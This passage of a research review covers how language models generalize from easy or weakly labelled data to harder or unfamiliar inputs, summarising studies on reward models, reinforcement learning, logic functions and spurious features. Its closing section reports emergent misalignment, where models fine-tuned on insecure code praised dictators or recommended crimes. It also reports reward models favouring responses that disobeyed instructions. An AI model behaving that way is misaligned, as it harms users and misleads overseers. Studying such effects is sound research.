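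Ten school questions cannot teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining, perhaps through an internal representation of whether a statement is true. The model would then generalize from the similarity between correct answers, whatever their subject or difficulty. The examples did more than show the answer format, because trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results. But Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They also needed known answers to score the hard questions, so their results do not extend to problems nobody can solve.

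### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* whether the ability to judge answers transfers better than the ability to write them. They used competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and gave the models solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. On the easier levels, they trained one model to write solutions and a reward model to score each step. They then used the reward model's scores to train the first model further.

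The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards a model's own answers, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| PPO, questions from all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
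| DPO, questions from levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, questions from all levels | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The best overall score was 34.0%, above the previous record of 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all levels. Nearly all of the improvement over the first row was on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems rose by 1.1 percentage points, or about three more problems solved out of about 260. With DPO, adding hard questions that only the reward model could score lowered accuracy on hard problems to 10.7%.

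The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote by its reward score. This beat an unweighted majority vote, and by more on the harder problems. In a separate programming test, a reward model trained on introductory tasks picked the best of 16 programs. The larger model solved 10.7% of interview-level tasks this way, up from 6.0% with a single program written without sampling. These results support the view that judging transfers better than writing, although reinforcement learning produced little of that advantage on hard problems.

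### Training on one tenth of the questions at a time

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They took difficulty from the answers of language models, using a method that testing organisations apply to exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

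Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. On their scale, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 units higher. They then divided each benchmark into ten equal parts by difficulty, trained a model on the questions and answers in one part, and tested it on the other nine. They did this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

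Gains were largest on questions close in difficulty to the training questions and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, training the largest model on the easiest tenth of questions improved its accuracy on the neighbouring tenths, but the benefit faded quickly on the harder half. Some models were less accurate on much harder questions than they had been without training. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions also lowered accuracy on easy ones.

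The pattern varied by dataset and model family. Training produced almost no gain anywhere on ARC, the school science questions that Hase and colleagues had also used. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen models transferred moderately well between difficulty levels, while Llama models mostly did not.

### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to how difficulty is measured. Questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. Across their datasets, the strongest correlation between a human measure and model difficulty was 0.56, and most were much weaker. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is among the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of dams is among the easiest. A training set that people consider easy may therefore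 contain many questions that are hard for a model, which would make transfer look broader than it is. This cannot be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with their model-based measure.

Narrower groups also make it easier to see where transfer stops. Hase and colleagues usually compared the easiest 30% or so of questions with the hardest 30%, and Sun and colleagues divided their problems into two halves, while Kordi and colleagues used ten groups. Kordi and colleagues also used only level 5 problems from the mathematics collection, so even their easiest tenth would count as hard in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

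The studies also measure success differently. The recovered gap expresses the gain from easy training as a share of the gain from hard training, while Kordi and colleagues report the change from the untrained model. The same model can therefore score well on the first measure and barely improve on the second. If hard training adds 2 points and easy training adds 1.6, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap, but a chart of raw gains would show almost no effect.

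The two studies also started from different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, so a few examples could draw out a lot of unused knowledge. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to answer questions. They adjusted all the parameters in five passes over as few as 75 examples, which may have damaged the models' existing abilities.

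The overlap account offers another possible explanation, that easy questions help only if some of them also contain the patterns needed for hard ones. Such overlap is plausible for arithmetic problems that differ mainly in length, but less so for a benchmark that mixes law, chemistry and history. None of the three studies measured overlap, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### Reinforcement learning on easier problems

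Artificial problems let researchers keep the patterns fixed and vary only the difficulty. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic word problems that require a chain of additions or subtractions, each using the result of the previous one. They trained models on problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to 18 steps. Their reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the average.

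| Accuracy before → after training | 5 steps (in training) | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 39% → 90% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 75% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 66% → 80% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 98% → 98% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

Every model improved on problems longer than any in its training data, although accuracy still fell as problems got longer. The reward also depended on using the required answer format, but learning the format explains little of the gain, because the smallest Llama model already solved 95% of one-step problems before training and so could already produce answers in that format.

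Supervised training on worked solutions was less reliable. On two other types of problem, it sometimes made models less accurate on the harder levels than they were without training. Mordig and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model rely on the particular structures in the solutions, while reinforcement learning encourages it to search for an answer. If so, Kordi and colleagues may have found weak transfer partly because they used supervised training.

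*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar difference. After training on 802 simpler tasks, Qwen models improved on more complex ones with every method except plain supervised training, and GRPO worked best. But when the test changed how a procedure was represented instead of its complexity, transfer was close to zero or negative. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns also solved some with four or five.

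In reinforcement learning, a model that never finds a correct answer to a hard problem never receives a reward for it. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites such problems as simpler variants and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. These problems had known answers and lacked only a usable reward, so the result is not a case of coverage expansion.

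The order of the training problems seems to matter less than their range of difficulty. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from going from easy to hard, compared with a random order. A more adaptive approach did help in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), which chose problems according to how much training on one difficulty level improved performance on others. With this approach, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.9% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 76.6% under the best fixed schedule. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models on their own answers, with feedback from another model. Using only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally gave worse results than using a mixture. So if correct labels for some hard problems are available, leaving them out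 usually worsens performance.

### Models that label slightly longer problems for themselves

When the distance from S to T is too large for one step, a model can cover it in stages, as in the gradual self-training of image classifiers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers and trained on its own answers along with the earlier data. Each later round used numbers one digit longer. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly without being given any more correct answers.

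The digits in this task ran from last to first, so each digit of the answer depended on only a few digits of the input. A 17-digit sum therefore consists almost entirely of steps that also occur in 16-digit sums. Lee and colleagues compare this to the overlap points of Shin and colleagues, because each new length combines familiar patterns with slightly harder ones.

Accuracy lost from one length to the next accumulates. In most rounds, the model was less accurate on the next length than the labels it had just trained on. If the model lost 1% of its accuracy each round, it would be down to 43% after the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits, but if it lost only 0.01%, it would still be at 99%. On addition in the usual digit order, which is harder for transformers, the model's performance collapsed within ten rounds.

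Lee and colleagues prevented the collapse by discarding suspect labels. Wrong answers to longer problems were often too short because the model had left out digits or steps. They therefore removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy on ordinary addition stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits, although training had started with numbers of at most 10 digits.

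For multiplication, Lee and colleagues also needed a vote among five models trained from different random starting points. They kept an answer only if at least four models agreed, and otherwise the group abstained, as a weak supervisor can. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Without filtering, a model trained on products of numbers with up to five digits was only 13.7% accurate on six-digit numbers after seven rounds. With both filters, models were nearly perfect on nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds.

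Voting works here because models with different starting points tend to make different mistakes. If they all made the same mistake, it would pass the vote and enter the next round's training data. Co-training fails in a similar way when page text and links share a misleading cue. The length filter also lets through wrong answers of the right length.

Lee and colleagues also trained models to find paths through mazes without loops, where a stronger check is possible. A program can confirm that every move is allowed, that the path ends in the right place and that it never visits the same point twice. Only one path meets all three conditions, so this check catches every mistake, even one that all the models agree on.

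## Logic functions with half the inputs withheld

A student can have perfect labels on S and still learn a rule that fails on T. In natural data it is hard to see which rule the student has learned, so some researchers use logic functions. The inputs are short lists of +1s and −1s, and we can write down the rules that fit the labels. The student sees every kind of input in S as often as needed, and none from T. In 2023, Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk called this setting "generalization on the unseen". Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, 2024) summarise the main result of that work and test how far it extends.

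### Two rules that agree on every label

Suppose the correct label is the product x₁x₂, and x₂ is +1 in every training input. Half of all possible inputs, those with x₂ = −1, then belong to T.

| x₁ | x₂ | Set | Rule x₁ | Rule x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | S | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | S | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | T | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | T | −1 | +1 |

The two rules agree on all of S and disagree on all of T. A student that prefers the simpler rule, x₁, makes no training errors but is wrong on every withheld input. It would have been right on all of them if the correct label had been x₁. The training data are identical in both cases, so no student can do well in both.

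In the terms used for the film reviews, a student that ignores x₂ treats two inputs as neighbours if they differ only in x₂. The student is perfectly robust, and every uncovered input has a covered neighbour. But when the label is x₁x₂, neighbours always have opposite labels. The same ambiguity can arise in image and language models, or between what is true and what a human would believe.

Standard learning theory does not remove the ambiguity, because its guarantees cover only new inputs of the kind seen in training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state one such guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n examples. If the correct rule takes k bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

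error on inputs like those in S ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With k = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.17%. More data lowers this bound toward zero, but the learner may still choose x₁ when the correct rule is x₁x₂.

### Degree as a measure of simplicity

Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 can be written as a sum of products of distinct inputs, with each product multiplied by a coefficient. Squares never appear, because x² is always 1. The degree of the function is the number of inputs in its longest product, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2.

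An interpolator is a function that matches every label on S, and a minimum-degree interpolator is one with the lowest possible degree. When several functions tie, the usual tie-break adds up each function's squared coefficients at each degree and compares the totals from the highest degree down. The function with the smaller total at the first degree where they differ is chosen.

If one input is always +1 in training, this preference leads the student to ignore it. On T, the student gives the label that would be correct if that input were +1. When labels are +1 or −1, the student's error rate on T is therefore the probability that flipping the input changes the correct label, known as the input's influence. The influence of x₂ is 0 if the label is x₁ and 1 if the label is x₁x₂.

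Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) proposed the low-degree preference and derived this connection in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. In one of their examples, with four inputs, the label is x₂x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1. With x₂ fixed at +1 in training, a low-degree student answers x₃ in the first case and x₃x₄ in the second. On T it is wrong whenever x₁ = +1, which is half the time. In experiments on functions of this type, the errors of ordinary neural networks and transformers stayed close to the influence.

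Other preferences lead to other answers on T. In the table above, a student that fits the labels with the smallest sum of squared coefficients would learn ½x₁ + ½x₁x₂. This equals x₁ on S and zero on T, so it does not determine a label on T. Abbe and colleagues also consider a student with a preference for short descriptions. In the four-input example, the correct rule always multiplies two adjacent inputs and uses x₁ only to choose the pair. That may be shorter to describe than the low-degree rule, which multiplies in one case but not in the other, so such a student could be right on T after training on the same labels.

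### What one label outside S can settle

Fixing x₂ is an extreme way to withhold data, but the problem remains when both inputs vary. Suppose training includes every combination of x₁ and x₂ except (−1, −1). At least one of the two inputs is then +1, so

(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0, which gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The right-hand side has degree 1 and fits every label on S. At (−1, −1) it equals −3, so a student that predicts its sign outputs −1, although the correct label is +1.

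In the original case, with x₂ always +1 in S, no number of extra labels from S would rule out x₁ or x₁x₂. A single label from T, such as the one for (+1, −1), would rule out one of them. If the student could learn only those two rules, that label would identify the correct one.

But a student that can learn any function can fit the labels another way. After we add the correct label for (+1, −1), which is −1, the student switches from x₁ to the lowest-degree fit, x₁ + x₂ − 1, and still gets (−1, −1) wrong. The number of outside labels needed therefore depends on which rules the student can represent and how it ranks them.

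### Where the preference is proved and where it is only observed

Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk proved the low-degree preference for random features models, as Pushkin and colleagues explain. These networks keep their random starting weights in the first layer, and training adjusts only the output weights. The proof covers functions that depend on a fixed number of inputs as the total number of inputs, d, grows without limit.

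Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights, so it uses x₁ rather than x₁x₂ when both fit. Each random feature depends only slightly on any one input, and even less on a product of inputs, so with d inputs, a term of degree k needs output weights of size roughly d^(k/2). With 100 inputs, that is about 10 for x₁ and 100 for x₁x₂.

The 2023 work also gives theoretical support for the preference for minimum-degree solutions in diagonal linear networks, a simplified model that multiplies each input by its own chain of weights. For transformers, the evidence is experimental. The preference is only approximate with larger learning rates, or in very wide networks whose features change during training. The learned function then keeps some higher-degree terms, and the researchers call it a leaky minimum-degree solution.

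Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated several of the transformer experiments, running each from five random starting points. The table shows three of their tasks. The last column is calculated from the formula for the minimum-degree interpolator, assuming all inputs are equally common in the test.

| Correct function | Withheld inputs | Accuracy on S | Accuracy on T | Squared error, all inputs | Squared error of exact minimum-degree rule |
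|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | both −1 | 100% | 0% | 1.41 | 4 |
| Majority of three inputs | first two both −1 | 100% | 60% | 0.35 | 1 |
| Sum of 15 products of three inputs | first three all −1 | 94% | 4% | 4.00 | 8 |

The minimum-degree rule for the majority task is right on half of T. The observed 60% is consistent with that, since results varied widely between runs. On all three tasks, the squared error was no more than half of what the exact rule would produce. Ma and colleagues report the error on T separately for a fourth task, where it was 15.0, while the exact rule would give 19.3. The transformers therefore seem to have learned leaky versions of the rule. Even so, every run gave the wrong answer on the product task.

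They then added a mask to the transformer's attention, which controls how much the network combines information from different positions. The mask is a set of adjustable terms that initially favours the combinations the correct rule needs. With it, accuracy on T rose to at least 99% on all three tasks. Masks with random values did not reliably help. Building the original mask's pattern into the network's ordinary starting weights did not reliably work either, because training tended to erase it, and accuracy on T stayed at 0% on the product task.

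The labels were the same throughout, so the mask supplied the missing information about T. Designing the mask required knowing which inputs interact. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge is much harder to get for language than for arithmetic or logic.

### A curriculum that raises the degree in stages

The low-degree preference can also make training more efficient. Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk propose Degree-Curriculum, which starts with inputs that contain few −1s and gradually admits inputs with more. If the training inputs each contain at most r −1s, exactly one function of degree r or less fits their labels. The student can therefore add the next degree to what it has already learned at each stage, instead of finding a high-degree product all at once.

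For the product of three inputs, x₁x₂x₃, the stages produce these functions:

| Training inputs | Lowest-degree fit | Value with two −1s (correct: +1) | Value with three −1s (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one −1 | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 | −3 | −5 |
| At most two −1s | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 | +1 | +7 |
| All inputs | x₁x₂x₃ | +1 | −1 |

At both early stages, the student gets the next group of inputs wrong. The curriculum works because it provides correct labels for that group, so it is not coverage expansion. If the student labelled the next group itself, as the small transformers did with longer sums, it would train on its own mistakes.

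The table also suggests why models trained on short problems can fail on longer ones. If each −1 stands for an active element, a longer problem may contain more active elements than any training example. A low-degree rule can fit every short problem and still fail as soon as there are more active elements.

### Inputs with more than two values

The low-degree preference is less dependable when inputs can take other values. Pushkin and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of 15 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. The label was again x₁x₂, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training. The linear rule x₁ + x₂ − 1 still fits every label, but the transformer consistently learned a function close to

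½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. For these values, the formula is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

| Withheld values of x₁ and x₂ | Correct label | Linear rule | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

So the transformer still learned a simple rule that fits S and is mostly wrong on T, but degree did not predict which rule it learned. With a learning rate ten times lower, its coefficients were still changing after six million training steps.

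Random features models can also learn a function that is not the lowest-degree fit. In one example, the label is always 1 and x₁ is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but a model with a quadratic activation function learns 0.4x₁ + 0.6, which falls to 0.2 when x₁ is −1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the bias toward the lowest degree returns if the values are encoded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the two-point case. With suitable polynomial activations, the bias also returns if the random first-layer weights are made extremely small while the number of inputs stays fixed.

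### Other ways to define the simpler rule

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, suggest measuring simplicity by program length. They use RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data. They give an example in which program length correctly predicts a transformer's behaviour and minimum degree does not.

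Program length can also explain successful generalization. A transformer trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers could count through sequences of 100 almost perfectly, and one short program handles both lengths. Zhou and colleagues also require that the training data be diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that fits S but fails on T. In practice, we cannot check this without knowing something about the correct labels on T.

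*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards functions whose output rarely changes when a single input flips. The theory predicts that some functions are effectively unlearnable, but transformers learned one of them at practical input lengths. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as data compression and finds that the preferred feature can depend on how much training data there is. More data from S may therefore change which feature a student uses without providing any evidence about T.

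None of these measures gives a general reason to trust the simpler rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of explanations of why neural networks generalise, concludes that those based on the simplicity of individual models still lack a proof connecting that simplicity to generalisation. The guarantee quoted earlier holds for an idealised learner that always finds the shortest rule, but it does not extend to T.

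Yang and colleagues show how preferring short rules can lead to the wrong rule. Suppose a string is valid if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 are valid. A rule that lists those two strings may be shorter than one that compares the counts, but it rejects every longer valid string.

A developer can rule out some shortcuts by limiting what the student reads. Yang and colleagues used the same worked solutions to train two six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. One model read the whole solution so far, while the other read only its current subproblem, including any answers passed back to it. The training solutions had at most 595 tokens, the units of text the models process.

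| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Reads whole solution | Reads current subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two models were about equally accurate up to the training limit. On the longest solutions, the model with access to everything did about as well as guessing one of ten digits. It could use cues from outside the current subproblem, such as an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training. The other model had no access to those cues, and most long solutions consisted of subproblems like the ones it had learned. This model's accuracy fell most on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were themselves longer than any in training.

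## Labels that spread along the wrong similarity

With logic functions, we can write down the wrong rule that a student learned. In photographs and text, the competing rule often relies on a spurious feature, which predicts the label on covered inputs but not on the others. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) illustrates this with cows, which usually appear in pastures, and camels, which usually appear in deserts. If a supervisor labels only typical photographs, S contains cows on grass and camels on sand, while T contains cows on sand and camels on grass. A student that groups photographs by background fits every label in S and is wrong about every photograph in T.

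A similarity structure is wrong for a task if it links uncovered inputs of one class to covered inputs of another, because a student that labels similar inputs alike then makes mistakes. For example, a cow on sand resembles the covered camels, so the student has to call it a camel. The four-node graph had the same fault once its clock photographs were linked more strongly to butterfly sketches than to clock sketches.

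### Why the expansion theorem still holds

This failure is consistent with the theorem of Lang and colleagues, because however we define the neighbourhoods, one of the theorem's conditions fails and its bound is useless. Among the cows, if neighbours are photographs with the same background, the student is perfectly robust, but a cow on sand has no neighbours among the covered cows, so the expansion constant c₁ is zero. If neighbours are photographs of the same animal, expansion is strong, but the student labels cows on grass and cows on sand differently, so it is not robust anywhere on T, and n is 1.

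Real similarity structures are usually only partly wrong, and the one-sided bound from the film reviews shows the effect. When n and q are zero, the error on T is at most d / (c₁(1 − a)). If the supervisor mislabels 5% of the covered cows (a = 0.05) and the student disagrees with it on 2% of them (d = 0.02), the bound is about 0.021/c₁.

| Expansion from uncovered to correctly labelled cows (c₁) | Bound on the error on T |
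|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.02 | none (the formula gives more than 100%) |

A developer would see the same low disagreement and stable answers in all three rows. Only c₁ differs, and estimating it requires true labels for T.

### Minority groups in the supervisor's data and the student's

Liu and colleagues analyse a milder case, in which the supervisor labels every input the student trains on. Their results therefore concern pseudolabel correction, but the minority group, such as cows on sand, plays a role similar to T's. This group makes up a share η_ℓ of the correctly labelled data that trained the supervisor, η_u of the data the supervisor labels for the student, and η_t of the test data.

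The task is to predict a number from core features, which describe the animal. A group feature describes how typical the background is. Both models can represent the correct answer, but the supervisor's features mix animal and background in more ways, so the supervisor makes more errors when it learns from limited, noisy labels.

The formulas are simplest when the two models encode the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of pseudolabels. Leaving out a factor common to both,

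supervisor's error = p + D(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + D(η_u − η_ℓ)².

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background dimensions in the supervisor's features, and D measures how far apart the two groups are. The supervisor is most accurate on backgrounds near the average of its training data. The student cannot copy how the supervisor's error varies with the background, so it learns the error at the average background of the student's data. If that average is far from the supervisor's, the student learns a large error and applies it everywhere.

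Suppose p is 2, D is 20, and the minority made up 40% of the supervisor's data but makes up half of the test data. The supervisor's error is then 2.2.

| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error | Gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.8 | −0.6 |

Even unlimited pseudolabels would not fix the student in the last row, because they all come from the same faulty supervisor. Liu and colleagues prove that when the two shares are equal, the student always improves on its supervisor given enough pseudolabels. The gain is smaller when the two models encode the background in similar ways, and the best share for the student's data can then differ from the supervisor's.

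The experiments paired five pretrained image networks as supervisors and students on four datasets in which a background or a person's gender or age predicts the label. Minority groups made up between 0% and 5% of the original training sets. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, the student's gain over it grew as the student's data became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on the original, unbalanced data, the gain was positive if the student's data were equally unbalanced, but shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Collecting more varied inputs for a biased supervisor to label can therefore reduce the student's gain.

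To remedy this, they retrain the student on the inputs it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the pseudolabels less severely. If the student gives the pseudolabel probability p, the loss is (1 − p^r)/r for some r between 0 and 1. At p = 0.01 and r = 0.5 this is 1.8, while the usual loss, −ln p, is 4.6, so a wrong pseudolabel influences the student less when the student gives it a low probability.

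Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and type of imbalance. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on the face dataset to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, a set of images whose backgrounds hint at the object's class. On Waterbirds, where land or water in the background predicts the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group rose by 21%. The three combinations that did not improve all had a biased supervisor and balanced student data. In that setting, choosing confident inputs mattered much more than changing the loss. This selection worked partly by discarding minority inputs, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. The method therefore makes better use of a biased supervisor, but it does not supply correct labels for the group the supervisor gets wrong.

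### Supervisors that label unfamiliar data

A supervisor can also mislabel inputs because they differ from those it learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a small image network on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the larger student was less accurate than its supervisor.

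They then used datasets with natural shifts. The supervisor trained on images from some camera locations, hospitals or years, then labelled images from others. The last column gives the accuracy of a student trained on true labels.

| Accuracy | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Student with RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
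| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

On ImageNet, the ordinary student closed about 61% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels. On the three shifted datasets, it closed 1.8% of the gap on average.

RAVEN, a proposed remedy, uses several supervisors trained from different random starting points. These supervisors differ in accuracy much more on shifted data than on familiar data, so it matters which one the student follows. The student first trains on inputs where all the supervisors agree, giving each the same weight. It then learns the weights along with its own parameters. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although training used no true labels. With three supervisors,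 RAVEN closed 16.1% of the gap on average, compared with 10.4% for equal weights.

That still leaves most of the gap. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a student that starts poorly may favour whichever supervisor resembles it most, so they begin with the easy inputs.

Shifts did less damage on text tasks. In one test, supervisors trained on which chatbot replies people found more helpful had to judge which replies were less harmful. The ordinary student closed 22% of the gap, and RAVEN closed 59%. The ordinary student closed about as much of the gap when its supervisors were trained on harmlessness, but it had three times as much training data in the shifted case.

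### Reward models that favour familiar text

A reward model trained on responses that people can check may later have to judge responses that they cannot. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studies how such training spreads, using 69 pairs of datasets. The model is trained on one dataset in each pair and tested on the other. In each test, it picks which of two responses follows an instruction better, so random guessing is right half the time.

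Many large shifts between training and test data seemed to do no harm. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems chose the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. But good responses in the training data both followed the instruction and read like the work of a helpful, knowledgeable person on the internet. Clymer and colleagues therefore wrote tests in which these properties conflict. One prompt is a request to name, without capital letters, an animal that barks, but it mentions a $100 reward for using capitals. After training on ordinary instructions, the model often preferred the disobedient response to such prompts. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones.

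Across all the tests, the reward model picked the correct response on only 66% of examples. It agreed on 70% with a simple rule that picks whichever response the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. The reward model's choices therefore tracked how familiar the text was more closely than whether the response followed the instructions.

The reward model may not have learned the rule from its training data. If it had, the model and the rule should make the same mistakes most often when the rule works well on that data, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that the model more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining, though they call the evidence for this weak. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on the tests designed to expose unwanted preferences.

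Accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of success on other data. On the 15 hardest shifts, a method that made perfect use of the model's abilities would have scored 48% on a measure of improvement over the simple rule. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, was 94% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but scored 4% on this measure under the shifts. A method that reads a direction from the model's internal activations was 86% accurate on the same kind of data and scored 12% under the shifts. It did no better than guessing, or barely better, on six of the 15.

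Later work found similar shortcuts in other reward models. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested models that judge responses about images and found an average accuracy of 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. A model trained on one dataset scored 100% on that dataset's test data but 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on another dataset. These drops came partly from models relying on cues in a single type of input, such as the text alone. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a standard reward classifier also failed on a test of superficial biases, while a model trained with richer feedback from a language model did much better.

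*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) isolates the problem using lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another. A reward model trained to find the odd one out among fruits can succeed by picking whatever is not a fruit. That rule is nearly useless on a list of vegetables with one intruder, and accuracy there was often close to the 20% expected from guessing. A method that also trained on unlabelled lists from the new category learned the intended rule, because the extra lists pushed the model towards features that work in both categories.

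### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original finding, published by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

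This effect is called emergent misalignment. The coding requests are the covered inputs, and all other questions are uncovered. The training examples fit both a rule of writing insecure code and a rule of answering as a careless or malicious author would. Only the second rule changes the answer to a question about history.

Researchers disagree about which similarity carries the behaviour. Nadaf looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model identical responses after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a small subspace. Removing this subspace throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up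 to 45.4% of the time. However, removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result does not separate the intended lesson from the unintended one. In Nadaf's runs with code, the educational version produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure one, so the original contrast may not hold for every model.

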